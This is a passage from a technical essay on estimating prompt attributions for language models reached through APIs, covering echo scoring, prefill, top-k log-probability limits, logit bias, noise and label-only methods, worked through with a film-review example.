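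EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* notes that longer continuations tend to have lower log-probabilities, which biases a model's choice between answers towards short ones. This bias mostly doesn't affect attributions for one fixed answer, because the answer has the same length under every perturbation. But a long answer has more tokens for the prompt to influence, so its attributions tend to be larger than those of a short answer. Dividing by the number of tokens, one of the remedies EleutherAI describes, makes the two easier to compare.

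### What a chat API returns instead

Suppose a customer removes the praise from the review and sends it to a chat API that returns top-k lists. The model writes "negative sure", with probabilities of .92 and .85.

The list for the first word still shows "positive" at .03, if $k$ is large enough. This is the right number, because the probability of the first word depends only on the prompt. The list for the second word shows "unsure" at, say, .10, but that is its probability after "negative". The chain rule requires its probability after "positive", which is .90 and which the API never computed.

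A developer could easily get a wrong score from this response in two ways:

- Adding up the log-probabilities of the words the model wrote gives −0.25 for the changed prompt. The praise then scores −0.80, as if it had made the positive answer less likely.
- Looking up the original words in the two lists gives .03 × .10 = .003. The praise then scores +4.76, almost twice the correct value, and its effect on "unsure" comes out as +1.95 instead of −0.25.

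The response contains no warning that either calculation is wrong.

In longer answers, most of the text usually comes after the point where the two versions diverge. If each original token had a 99% chance of remaining the model's choice, a 100-token answer would stay unchanged after a perturbation only about 37% of the time. The first difference can also be trivial. If the original answer starts with "The film" and the new one with "This film", every later list depends on "This", even if both answers make the same judgement.

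Anyone who controls the prompt can avoid the problem by asking for a one-token answer. This is probably the best option for classification questions, but it doesn't help explain a paragraph the model has already written.

### Echo, and how OpenAI withdrew it

OpenAI's older completions endpoint continued whatever text the customer sent, without dividing it into conversational turns. The endpoint's reference page lists an "echo" option, which returns the prompt along with the completion. When the customer also requested log-probabilities, echo gave one for every token in the customer's text. Setting the maximum completion length to zero stopped the model from adding anything.

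This let a customer score a fixed answer in a single call. For the film review, a customer would send each of the eight versions followed by "positive unsure" and add up the last two log-probabilities each time. Eight calls would be enough however long the answer was. The forum thread *Is `logprobs` being deprecated* describes a similar use, in which several answers are generated under one prompt and then ranked by how likely they are under another.

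The log-probabilities varied slightly between identical calls. In *Possible bug?*, a user scored the text "Is this a bug?" twice with text-davinci-003. The log-probabilities totaled −10.256 the first time and −10.252 the second, a difference of about 0.4% in the probability of the text. Another participant suspected that OpenAI was sending requests to several slightly different copies of a model. This noise wouldn't matter for the film review, where even removing the running time changes the log-probability of "positive" by about 0.10, but it could be larger than the effects of single words in a very long prompt.

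OpenAI withdrew log-probabilities for echoed text in stages. In *gpt 4 api general availability*, it labelled the completions interface "legacy" and announced that the interface's older models would close on 4 January 2024. Customers of text-davinci-003 were to move to a new model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. That model came out in September 2023 and gave log-probabilities for up to five alternatives per returned token, which Willison (2023), in *LLM 0.11*, called the most interesting feature of completion models. In October OpenAI stopped returning log-probabilities for echoed text from the new model. CAPPr, a software library that classifies text by scoring fixed answers, therefore excludes gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct from the completion models it supports.

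OpenAI later added log-probabilities to its chat endpoint, but only for text the model generates. In the forum thread *Logprobs are missing from the Chat endpoints*, a developer who relied on prompt log-probabilities for a core product said that losing them would speed up a move to open models. One theory among users was that OpenAI didn't want people measuring how well its models knew copyrighted text.

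After January 2024, only two base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002, still supported echo with log-probabilities. Base models are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, so attributions computed on them revealed little about the models most customers used. OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduled both for shutdown on 28 September 2026. By November they were no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns, which suggests that they closed on time. The recommended replacements were GPT-5 mini and GPT-4.1 mini, which are themselves due to close in December 2026 and January 2027.

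### Forcing the answer one token at a time

The customer can also get the same numbers, more slowly, by using prefill. To score "positive unsure" on the prompt without the praise, the customer first makes an ordinary request and reads the probability of "positive", .03, from the top-k list. A second request supplies "positive" as the start of the answer and asks for one more token. The list now gives "unsure" a probability of .90, so the full answer's probability is .03 × .90 = .027.

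The request for token $t$ contains the changed prompt and the first $t-1$ tokens of the original answer. An answer of $T$ tokens therefore needs $T$ calls for each perturbation, whereas echo needed one. The film review takes 16 calls instead of eight. A Shapley estimate with 200 perturbations and a 50-token answer takes 10,000 calls instead of 200, and each call resends the whole prompt.

A customer can make fewer calls by letting the model write freely until its answer differs from the original. The lists already hold the right probabilities up to and including the first token that differs. The customer then prefills the original answer through that token and lets the model continue. Without sampling, the model departs from "positive" in three of the eight versions of the review, so 11 calls are enough if the original words are always on the lists. This method saves the most calls when perturbations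 rarely change the wording.

Prefill also introduces a technical risk, because the server has to split the customer's text into tokens again. If a prefill ends in the middle of a word, the server may split it into different tokens from the ones the model originally wrote, and the next list then applies to a slightly different token sequence.

The larger obstacle is that the method needs prefill and log-probabilities from the same API. DeepSeek's ordinary chat model offered both in 2025. With Claude models, customers could use prefill only to fix the start of an answer and then sample the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 don't support prefill at all, and Anthropic recommends using the system prompt (standing instructions that come before a conversation) instead.

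Instructions control the format of an answer well, but they are a poor way to fix the answer for an attribution. Telling the model to begin with "positive" makes that word nearly certain regardless of the review. The instruction also adds text to the prompt, and the model may not treat a word it was told to write the same way as a verdict it produced without being told. The same objection applies to pasting the first half of the answer into the user's message and asking for the next word.

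### What attribution software expects

The standard tools are designed for models that allow fixed-answer scoring. Captum's language-model module needs a model object it can run; according to its code, a wrapper function won't do. For each perturbation, the module runs the model to get the log-probability of the first target token, appends that token to the input, repeats this for the remaining target tokens, and sums the log-probabilities. This takes one run per token instead of a single pass, but the module can reuse earlier computation, so the extra work is modest.

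Captum uses the log-probability of the whole target by default, with the plain probability as an option. The default is sensible for long answers because 100 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each have a joint probability of about two in ten billion. Captum can split scores by output token for leave-one-out and Shapley values, but not for LIME.

*Add Remote LLM Support for Perturbation-Based Attribution via RemoteLLMAttribution and VLLMProvider* (saichandrapandraju, 2025) proposes extending Captum to models on remote servers. It keeps the attribution methods but replaces the local model with network requests. Each request contains the changed prompt followed by the target, and asks for log-probabilities of the combined text. The code uses a local copy of the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) to count the tokens in the target, then adds up that many values from the end of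 the response. If the local tokenizer didn't match the server's, the code would add up the wrong values.

Scoring a fixed answer under a changed prompt uses the echo method, which works with vLLM, open-source software for serving models. According to *What is the purpose of prompt logprobs?*, a thread on vLLM's forum, the prompt logprobs setting is for tasks such as scoring completions without generating new tokens. Another thread, *Given a completion text for a fixed prompt text*, adds that vLLM computes log-probabilities before applying the temperature, so a host's temperature setting doesn't distort the scores.

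The proposal uses OpenAI's software to send requests in a format many servers accept, but that doesn't make it work with OpenAI's own models. While reviewing saichandrapandraju's code, a Captum developer suggested adding a version for OpenAI, then dropped the idea after finding that newer OpenAI models didn't seem to allow this kind of scoring.

Software for testing models has the same problem. In *Loglikelihood is not supported* (arulp18), a user tried to run three standard language tests on OpenAI's chat models, including SST-2, which asks whether sentences from film reviews are positive or negative. The program normally scores each permitted answer and picks the most likely one, but with a chat model it stopped with a "not implemented" error. A written answer of "positive" or "negative" would be enough to grade the test, but it wouldn't provide the probabilities of the answers the model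 didn't give.

### A method that also scores the prompt

The method that Shilpika and colleagues proposed in May 2026 requires even more. Its score for the prompt token at position $\mu$ is

$$A_\mu = \log \frac{p(r \mid x)}{p(r \mid x_{-\mu})}$$

where $r$ is the model's original response and $x_{-\mu}$ is the prompt with that token unknown. The top of the fraction is ordinary fixed-answer scoring. The bottom is an average over every token $w$ that could fill the gap:

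$$p(r \mid x_{-\mu}) = \sum_w p(r \mid x_{\mu \to w})\; p(w \mid x_{-\mu})$$

Here $x_{\mu \to w}$ is the prompt with $w$ in the gap. The weight $p(w \mid x_{-\mu})$ depends on the text on both sides of the gap, but a language model predicts only from left to right. Shilpika and colleagues therefore compute the weight with Bayes' rule, which reverses a conditional probability. They multiply the probability of $w$ after the earlier text by the probability of the later prompt text once $w$ is in place, then divide by the sum of these products over all candidates.

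Suppose the text is "The acting is superb but the plot drags" and "superb" is the unknown token. The method needs the probability of "fine", "awful" and every other token after "The acting is", and the probability of "but the plot drags" after each of them. "Awful" gets little weight because "but" would be an odd way to introduce a second complaint. The method therefore needs log-probabilities for the prompt as well as the response. Taken literally, it also scores one complete text for every vocabulary token at each position in the prompt. With a vocabulary of 200,000, a 20-token prompt would need about four million texts, although skipping very unlikely replacements could greatly reduce this number.

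Shilpika and colleagues note that the necessary probabilities are easy to get when a model runs locally rather than through a chatbot or a vendor's API. They tested the method on seven prompts and eight open models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, so its behaviour on large models is unknown.

In one example, a small Llama model gave a garbled response to a question about the Cassini space probe. The second half of the word "Passage" in the prompt had a negative score, and replacing "Passage" with "Sentence" produced a more coherent response. The score helped identify a part of the prompt worth changing, but it didn't predict the improvement, because a negative score means that the garbled response would, on average, have been more likely with other tokens in that position.

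### When hidden reasoning comes before the answer

Everything so far assumes that the answer directly follows the prompt. A reasoning model first writes a chain of reasoning, $r$ from here on, and the probability of its answer is an average over all the chains it might have written:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r)$$

There are far too many possible reasoning chains to sum over. If an API returns a log-probability for the final answer, it is $\log p(y \mid x, r)$ for the one chain the model sampled.

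Suppose the model reasons about the film review before giving a one-word verdict, and the overall probability of "positive" is still .50 for the full review and .03 without the praise. The model writes "positive" with probability .99 after a chain of reasoning that concludes "positive", and with probability .01 after any other chain. Then half of the chains for the full review conclude "positive", as do about 2% of those for the review without the praise.

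The praise has a large effect, $\log(.50/.03) = 2.81$. But if a researcher keeps a chain that concludes "positive" and removes the praise from the prompt, the probability of the answer stays at .99, so the praise scores zero. Holding the chain fixed leaves out the praise's influence, which came from making that chain more likely.

Letting the model reason from scratch under each prompt doesn't give the right score either. Comparing one run on each version of the prompt gives about +4.60 in 49% of cases, 0 in 50%, and −4.60 in 1%. Averaging over many runs helps only if the researcher averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm. Averaging the log-probabilities gives about 2.20, no matter how many runs there are.

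Each returned probability is close to 0 or 1, so their average is almost the same as the share of runs in which the model answered "positive", which a customer can count from the text alone. When a model reasons its way to a definite conclusion, log-probabilities for the final answer add little information beyond the answers themselves.

The score of zero does answer a narrower question, namely whether the prompt still affects the verdict once the reasoning is settled. With an open model a researcher can investigate both routes, because the chain is available as text. Treating the reasoning and the answer as one long target gives

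$$\log p(r, y \mid x) = \log p(r \mid x) + \log p(y \mid x, r)$$

which credits the praise for making the chain more likely. Unfortunately it also explains the chain's wording. A chain of several hundred tokens can easily outweigh a one-word verdict, so a part of the prompt may score highly just because the reasoning quotes it. With a closed model that hides its reasoning, the customer can't compute this score at all.

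Switching off the reasoning would remove the difficulty where the API allows it. Claude Fable 5.2 decides when and how much to reason, and asking it to answer without deliberating didn't stop it from reasoning in Anthropic's tests at medium effort and above. A perturbation could therefore change the amount of reasoning as well as its content. The reasoning also counts towards the output limit, so a request for a single token, the basic step in token-by-token scoring, could end before the model writes any of its answer.

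## When only the most likely tokens are returned

A top-k list leaves blanks in the table from which we calculate an attribution, but it also limits how likely each missing token can be. On the probability scale, these limits are often tight enough to be useful. But on the log scale, which Captum uses by default, there is no lower limit, so the number a developer fills in for a missing token can determine the result.

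### How likely a missing token can be

A missing token can't be more likely than the last token on the list, or it would have taken that token's place. Nor can it be more likely than all the probability the list leaves over. Write $p_{(1)}, \dots, p_{(k)}$ for the listed probabilities. The probability $p$ of any missing token then satisfies

$$0 \le p \le \min\Big(p_{(k)},\; 1 - \sum_{j=1}^{k} p_{(j)}\Big)$$

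*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) used this upper limit when measuring the opinions models express when answering multiple-choice questions.

A missing token's probability can't exceed that of the least likely token listed or the total probability left over, and either limit can be the tighter one. In an OpenAI example response that lists two tokens, "Hello" has a log-probability of about −0.32 and "Hi" has one of −1.32, which are probabilities of 72.8% and 26.7%. Only 0.4% is left over, so no other token can be more likely than that. The documentation of *logprobe*, a program that checks log-probabilities for errors, has an example with five greetings that account for 79.7% of the probability. More than a fifth is left over, but the last greeting listed, "Good", has only 0.8%, so no missing token can have more than that.

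A token missing from a list of the $k$ most likely tokens can have a probability of at most $1/(k+1)$, because each listed token is at least as likely as the missing one and the $k+1$ probabilities can't add up to more than one. This limit is 33% for a list of two, 17% for a list of five and 4.8% for a list of 20. In 2023, when OpenAI still returned up to 100 tokens, the limit for a full list was below 1%.

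The lower limit on a missing token's probability is zero, which has no logarithm, so its log probability has no lower limit. A missing token could have a probability of 4% or of four in a billion. These probabilities differ by only about 0.04, but their natural logs are −3.2 and −19.3.

One word can also appear on the list in several forms. OpenAI's help page on logit bias warns that a leading space or a capital letter can change how a word splits into tokens, so "mixed" and "Mixed" may be listed separately. The probability of a verdict is then the sum of the probabilities of its variants, and the probability of each missing variant has its own limit. With three possible verdicts, a list of twenty tokens usually has room for the variants, but a list of five may not.

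### The film review with two tokens per position

If an API returned only the two most likely tokens for each version of the film review, the limits on "mixed" would be as follows.

| Parts present | First token | Second token | Left over | What we know about "mixed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | "positive" .40 | "negative" .35 | .25 | 0 to .25 |
| A | "positive" .90 | "negative" .04 | .06 | 0 to .04 |
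| B | "negative" .90 | "positive" .05 | .05 | 0 to .05 |
| C | "negative" .60 | "positive" .20 | .20 | 0 to .20 |
| A, B | "positive" .55 | "mixed" .25 | .20 | .25 |
| A, C | "positive" .80 | "mixed" .10 | .10 | .10 |
| B, C | "negative" .92 | "positive" .03 | .05 | 0 to .03 |
| A, B, C | "positive" .50 | "mixed" .28 | .22 | .28 |

"Positive" is on all eight lists, so its attributions are the same as with full access. "Mixed" is missing from five.

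Each Shapley value is a weighted sum of these eight numbers, some with a plus sign and some with a minus sign. To find the highest possible value, we set the missing numbers with a plus sign to their upper limits and those with a minus sign to zero. For the praise this gives

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(.04 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{6}(.25 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{6}(.10 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{3}(.28 - 0) = .165$$

Doing the reverse gives the lowest possible value.

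| Part | Lowest | True value | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (praise) | +.017 | +.142 | +.165 |
| B (complaint) | −.022 | +.097 | +.123 |
| C (running time) | −.072 | +.022 | +.098 |

Only the sign of the praise is certain. The three intervals overlap, which seems to leave the ranking open as well, but this is too pessimistic, because the same missing numbers enter more than one score. With three parts, the difference between two Shapley values simplifies to

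$$\phi_A - \phi_B = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(A) - v(B)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(AC) - v(BC)\big]$$

The smallest possible difference between the praise and the complaint is ½(0 − .05) + ½(.10 − .03) = +.01. The smallest possible difference between the praise and the running time is ½(0 − .20) + ½(.25 − .03), also +.01. So the praise did the most to make "mixed" likely, whatever the missing numbers are, but the order of the other two parts is still unknown.

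Longer lists narrow the intervals quickly. In the Shapley formula, the weights of the prompts that contain a part add up to one, and so do the weights of the prompts that lack it. An interval is therefore at most $2/(k+1)$ wide, or .095 for a list of 20 tokens. It is usually much narrower, because most lists leave less probability for the unlisted tokens than in the worst case.

Leave-one-out does better than Shapley values here. It uses only the full review and the three versions with one part removed, and "mixed" is missing from only one of those four lists. The complaint scores exactly +.18 and the running time exactly +.03, as with full access, while the praise's score is only known to be between +.25 and +.28. This advantage depends on the target being on the list for the full prompt, and leave-one-out still counts combined effects twice.

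On the log scale, even the sign of the praise's Shapley value is unknown. The value rises without limit as the probability of "mixed" for the empty review approaches zero, and falls without limit as the probability of "mixed" for the praise alone approaches zero. The praise's leave-one-out score is at least log(.28/.03) = 2.23 and has no upper limit; the true score is 2.64.

### Filling the gaps

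Attribution software usually needs a number for every perturbation, so developers substitute a value when the API doesn't return a probability. The table shows how some common substitutes affect the Shapley values for "mixed".

| Scale | Value used for a missing token | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | true value | +.142 | +.097 | +.022 |
| Probability | zero | +.152 | +.102 | +.027 |
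| Probability | last listed probability | −.003 | −.033 | −.033 |
| Probability | upper limit | +.030 | .000 | .000 |
| Log | true value | +1.70 | +0.70 | +0.24 |
| Log | −5 | +2.29 | +0.95 | +0.49 |
| Log | −10 | +5.63 | +1.78 | +1.32 |
| Log | last listed log-probability | +0.17 | −0.32 | −0.08 |

Replacing the missing probabilities with zero works well on the probability scale because they are small. A fixed low value, or floor, is much riskier on the log scale, because lowering it by one unit adds two thirds of a unit to the praise's score. The researcher can therefore make the praise look as influential as they like, and a reader who doesn't know the floor can't tell.

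*Self-Comparison for Dataset-Level Membership Inference in Large (Vision-)Language Models* (2024) uses a floor of this kind to test whether a model was trained on a particular dataset. When the next word of a text isn't among the tokens the API returns, the method gives that word a low constant probability. This is reasonable for a method that depends mostly on whether the word was unlikely, but an attribution also depends on how unlikely it was.

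Replacing a missing token's value with the last listed value looks more careful, since the true value can't be higher. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) did this in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, using a system that repeatedly sends the same prompt to an API to detect changes in the model. The method suits this use because a token that drops off the list in one call out of ten probably has a value close to the last one listed.

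Attribution changes the prompt, which also changes the last listed value. For the empty review, that value is the .35 probability of "negative", which is far too high an estimate of the .02 probability of "mixed". All three parts therefore get negative scores, although all three made "mixed" more likely. The tighter upper limit that Santurkar and colleagues used avoids the wrong signs, but completely hides the effects of the complaint and the running time.

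Some studies divide the missing probability among several tokens. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) takes models' answers to multiple-choice questions from lists of 20 tokens. It splits the remainder equally among the missing options, but caps each share at the probability of the least likely listed option. It warns that one missing option might have most of the remainder, so an equal share is not a limit on the true probability. If a list contains no valid option, the study assumes that all options are equally likely. For the film review, that rule would give "mixed" a probability of .33 even though every verdict was improbable.

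Both studies of opinions then rescale the answer probabilities to add up to one. This can distort scores that were correct. If we rescaled each two-token list, "positive" would rise from .50 to .64 for the full review, and from .80 to .89 for the review without the complaint. The complaint's leave-one-out score would shrink from −.30 to −.25, even though the API had returned both numbers needed to calculate it correctly. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) avoids this by adding an "other" entry that holds all the missing probability. This leaves the listed values unchanged but makes the distribution's total spread slightly too low.

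Other researchers don't fill in missing probabilities. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) adds up the probabilities of the valid answers in a list of five tokens. If the total is less than .90, the study excludes that case from any analysis that needs the whole distribution. This is a good rule for describing a distribution of answers, but not for attributions. With two-token lists, it would exclude four versions of the review, including the full one, where the two listed verdicts add up to .78. It would keep the praise alone, the complaint alone, and the complaint with the running time, even though "mixed" is missing from all three.

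We could instead drop every perturbation where the target is missing. For "mixed", that leaves three versions of the review, all of which contain the praise. A regression such as LIME could still estimate the effects of the complaint and the running time, at +.18 and +.03, but not the effect of the praise, which is the largest. A target tends to be missing when the prompt lacks whatever supported it, so dropping those perturbations removes the comparisons that matter most.

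When the target is often missing, reporting intervals is the most honest choice, and it needs no extra calls. If the software can't produce intervals, the next best option is probably to work on the probability scale with zeros for the missing values, then repeat the calculation with their upper limits. In the film review, the praise ranks first in both calculations, but the apparent effects of the other two parts disappear when the upper limits are used. Showing both results would at least let readers see which findings depend on the missing probabilities.

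### Contrastive targets

A contrastive target compares two tokens, so the list must include both. If it does, the result is exact. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) point out in *Surrogate Fidelity* that a customer can't work out individual logits from a short list, but can still calculate the difference between two listed tokens' logits.

With two-token lists, "positive" and "mixed" appear together for three versions of the film review. This gives two exact leave-one-out scores, −1.50 for the complaint and −0.21 for the running time. Scoring the praise requires both probabilities for the review without it. There, "positive" has a probability of .03 and "mixed", which is not on the list, has at most that, so the praise scores at most +0.58. The true score is +0.17, but the list is equally compatible with a score of −5.

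Filling in missing values is even riskier here than for an ordinary target. The true contrastive Shapley value of the praise is +0.13, but it becomes −3.79 with a floor of −10 for "mixed", −0.46 with a floor of −5, and +1.66 with the last listed value. Since the praise raises both answers by similar amounts, its contrastive score is a small difference between two large numbers, and an error in either one can easily be larger than the score itself.

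Choosing the two most common verdicts, "positive" and "negative", doesn't fully solve the problem. "Negative" is missing from the list for the full review, so the comparison lacks a value for the most important input.

Chlenski and colleagues showed that the method is practical when the model chooses from a limited set of answers. They calculated leave-one-out scores for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite through APIs that return top-k lists. In one test, they used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. They removed one sentence at a time from 3,270 prompts, for a total of 27,516 removals, and measured the change in the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. They chose classification partly because the top tokens are then usually variants of the permitted answers. They expect many more missing values in open-ended text.

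Contrastive explanations work best when the alternative was also a likely output. If a doctor asks why a system didn't suggest a rare disease, the token for that disease will probably be missing from the returned list for at least some of the perturbed inputs.

### How much a list of 20 leaves out

The two-token list was an extreme case. To find out how much is missing from longer lists, Sneiderman (2026), in *What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities*, ran four open models on his own hardware, where he could read about 99,000 log-probabilities per position. He then repeated his measurements with the lists cut to various lengths, from one token up.

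For multiple-choice questions he measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The calibration error was the same with five tokens as with 99,000. He also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is negligible, and all four models passed.

Sneiderman collected 140 completions of open-ended text, with 1,000 log-probabilities per position. At about one token in five, a list of the 20 most likely tokens left out more than 1% of the probability. At every list length, the missing probability was roughly 100 times larger than for multiple-choice questions.

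Measurements with *logprobe*, which Sneiderman also wrote, show how much this depends on the task. For a piece of creative writing by GPT-4o-mini, lists of 20 left out an average of 1.15% of the probability over 150 positions. For a factual answer, lists of five left out 0.10%, and for code almost nothing. For GPT-2, a small, old model, lists of five left out 30%, and more than half at two of the nine positions. These are single examples, so they give only a rough idea of the range.

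None of this measures attributions. Calibration depends mainly on the probability of the answer the model chose, which is nearly always at the top of the list. An attribution tracks one token's probability across many changed prompts, including some where that token is unlikely. The total probability missing from the list isn't the right measure either, because a list can cover 99.9% of the probability and still omit the target token. The target's probability could then be anywhere below 0.1%, which is a very wide range on a log scale.

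Long answers make this worse because their log-probability is a sum over positions, and a single missing token removes the lower limit on the whole sum. Suppose a customer scores a fixed answer of 50 tokens one token at a time, and each token has a 2% chance of being off the list under a changed prompt. About 64% of the changed prompts would then have at least one missing token.

Researchers could easily test the effect of short lists directly by calculating attributions for an open model from its complete probabilities, then recalculating them from only the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens and comparing the results. No published study appears to do this. Chlenski and colleagues come closest, since they calculated attributions from real top-k lists, but they compared different models with one another, so their results don't separate the effect of short lists from real differences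 between models.

No one has tested this yet, but based on the arithmetic, lists of 20 tokens probably distort attributions for a classifier's chosen answer only slightly. For an unlikely alternative, they should distort attributions only moderately on the probability scale, but the error could be any size on the log scale.

### Logit bias, a former remedy

Until March 2024, OpenAI customers could recover the exact probability of a token missing from the list, because the returned log-probabilities included any logit bias. A customer could add enough bias to bring the token onto the list, read its inflated probability $p'$ and calculate the original probability $p$.

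A bias of $b$ multiplies the token's exponentiated logit by $e^b$ and leaves all the others alone. After the softmax, the new probability is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^b}{1 - p + p\,e^b}$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{p'}{e^b - p'(e^b - 1)}$$

For the empty review, "mixed" has a probability of .02 and isn't among the top two tokens. With a bias of 5, its probability becomes .752, which puts it first. Since $e^5$ is about 148.4, the formula gives .752 / (148.4 − .752 × 147.4) = .02, which matches the original probability.

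Finlayson and colleagues derived a version of this formula for several tokens at once, and found that it breaks down for large biases. With the maximum bias of 100, $p'$ is so close to one that a computer rounds it to exactly one, and the formula then returns a probability of one for any token. Their solution was to compare the token with another one, $r$, that has no bias and stays on the list:

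$$\log p = \log p' - b - \log p'_r + \log p_r$$

Here $p_r$ is the probability of the reference token in the ordinary call and $p'_r$ is its probability in the call with the bias. This avoids subtracting two nearly equal numbers. A list of $k$ tokens has room for the reference and $k-1$ others, so one extra call can recover the probabilities of $k-1$ missing tokens. The film review would have needed five calls, one for each gap, on top of the original eight.

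Researchers used the setting routinely. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) gave every candidate answer a bias of 100 so that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would return its log-probability. Equal biases cancel when we subtract one candidate's log-probability from another's, so contrastive targets need no correction. The probabilities do change, because the candidates now share almost all of the total. For the empty review, "positive", "negative" and "mixed" would rise from .40, .35 and .02 to .52, .45 and .03. Google's LaMDA, PaLM and Flan-PaLM needed no bias, because the study's researchers could request the log-probabilities of up to four specific tokens.

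An API that returned no probabilities still allowed a slower method. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) set the temperature to zero, so that the model always output its most likely token, and searched for the smallest bias that made it output the missing token instead. That bias equals the gap between the two tokens' logits. The search doubles the bias until the output switches, then repeatedly halves the range containing the switching point. For "mixed" in the empty review, the gap is log(.40/.02) = 3.0, and finding it to within .01 takes about a dozen calls. Each token takes one call per bit of precision. Morris and colleagues wanted the whole distribution, so they had to repeat the search for every token in the vocabulary, but an attribution usually needs only one or two tokens per perturbation.

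OpenAI closed the faster route in early March 2024, the same month Carlini and colleagues published their research on what log-probabilities and logit bias revealed when combined. According to a user in the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, the bias still influenced which token the model wrote but no longer changed the returned log-probabilities. A participant in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* noticed that a strong negative bias no longer removed tokens from the list, which had been another way to reveal less likely ones. The same participant reported that customers could now get 20 tokens per position instead of five. Users therefore lost exact values for tokens outside the list, but the maximum possible probability of such a token fell from 17% to 4.8%.

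The slower search doesn't depend on biased log-probabilities, so in principle it still works after the change. It can also be combined with a top-k list to find a missing token's probability. The list gives the probability of the top token, and the search gives the gap between the two tokens. Finding the five missing probabilities in the film review would take about 60 calls. But the method requires a model that accepts both logit bias and a temperature of zero, and OpenAI promises logit bias only on "supported" chat models, so a customer would have to test each one.

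### Noise, rounding and placeholder values

The values that do appear on a list can also be wrong, or at least less exact than their many decimal places suggest.

The crudest problem is that OpenAI reports a placeholder of −9999.0 as the log-probability when the token the model wrote is outside the top 20, to signal that the token is very unlikely. The placeholder is harmless when converted to a probability, because it becomes zero, but on the log scale it acts as an absurdly low floor. Using it for the missing values in the two-token example would give the praise a Shapley value of about 6,665. It would also distort averages over many prompts, because a single placeholder could outweigh thousands of real values.

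Some software labels raw logits as log-probabilities. *logprobe* detects this by checking for positive values, which log-probabilities cannot have, and for lists whose probabilities add up to more than one. In one of its examples, the token "quick" is listed with a log-probability of 4.28. An ordinary attribution based on such values would be meaningless, but a contrastive one would still be correct because it depends only on the difference between two logits.

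Rounding is harder to notice. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (2026), Zhang, Rando and colleagues worked out from a single API response how precisely a model stores its logits. The softmax turns logits into log-probabilities by shifting them all by the same amount, so the team searched for a shift that would turn the 20 returned values back into numbers that a given storage format can represent. They found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 use FP32, a 32-bit format with about seven significant digits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 use BF16, a 16-bit format with two or three.

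In BF16, neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If a model's logits are in that range, the gap between two tokens' logits can only change in steps of 0.125, each of which changes the ratio of their probabilities by about 13%. In the film review, the running time has a contrastive leave-one-out score of −0.21, but a model with such logits would produce a multiple of 0.125 instead, perhaps −0.125 or −0.25. Ordinary targets have a similar error. Removing the running time changes the log-probability of "positive" by only about 0.10, less than one step. Repeating the call may not help, since the rounding can be the same every time.

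Log-probabilities also vary between identical calls. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks and found that each token's log-probability fluctuated around an average. One reason they give is that a server processes many customers' requests together, and the other requests in the batch slightly affect the result. The other is that successive calls may go to different hardware. Finlayson and colleagues had seen similar variation in 2024 and treated it as a random choice among a few fixed sets of outputs.

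This noise affects attributions directly, because every score is a difference between noisy numbers. If one log-probability has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and we average $n$ calls for each prompt, a leave-one-out score on the log scale has a standard error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$$

A leave-one-out score smaller than about twice its standard error can't be told apart from zero. With $\sigma = .02$ and one call per prompt, the threshold is about .06, so the running time's effect on "positive" would be just large enough to detect. A single word in a long prompt might change the log-probability by only .01, and detecting that would take 32 calls for each version of the prompt. Shapley values are less sensitive to noise because they average over several comparisons. With three parts and one call per version, their standard error is about $0.75\sigma$, compared with $1.4\sigma$ for leave-one-out.

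A customer can estimate $\sigma$ by sending the original prompt just ten times before starting. If the target appears on only some of the returned lists, averaging only the calls where it appears would overestimate its probability, because it is missing when its value is low.

Averaging removes random variation but not a lasting change in the model. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. All but three of these changes affected open-weight models, and none affected the 19 OpenAI endpoints. Two of the providers they contacted said they couldn't share details.

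If the model changes halfway through an attribution, the perturbations before and after the change are run on two different models, and the difference between the models looks like an effect of the prompt. Sending the perturbations in random order spreads this error over all the parts of the prompt. Repeating the original prompt at regular intervals shows whether the model changed, and takes only a few extra calls.

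## When only the answer is returned: labels and repeated sampling

When an API returns only text, a customer can still fill in the table of perturbations in two ways. The cheaper way is to send each perturbation once and record whether the model gave the target answer. The more expensive way is to send each perturbation many times and use the fraction of responses that give the target answer to estimate the probability that the API withholds.

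### Attribution from labels alone

Label-only attribution sets the value function to 1 if the model gives the target answer and 0 if it gives any other. Leave-one-out, Shapley values and LIME can all use these values without modification. But the values can change only when the most likely token changes, which is why Christoph Molnar predicted rough results in *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*.

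The film review bears this out. Taking the most likely word as the model's answer, the Shapley values are as follows.

| Part | "positive", true | "positive", label-only | "mixed", true | "mixed", label-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (praise) | +.507 | +.667 | +.142 | 0 |
| B (complaint) | −.303 | −.333 | +.097 | 0 |
| C (running time) | −.103 | −.333 | +.022 | 0 |

For "positive", the signs are right and the praise still ranks first. However, the complaint and the running time tie, even though the complaint's true effect is three times as large. They tie because each turns the empty review from "positive" to "negative", and neither changes the answer once the praise is there. The complaint lowers the probability of "positive" to .05 and the running time lowers it only to .20, but both count as one lost answer. Label-only leave-one-out is even cruder, giving the praise +1 and the other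 two parts zero, because removing either of those two from the full review leaves the answer at "positive".

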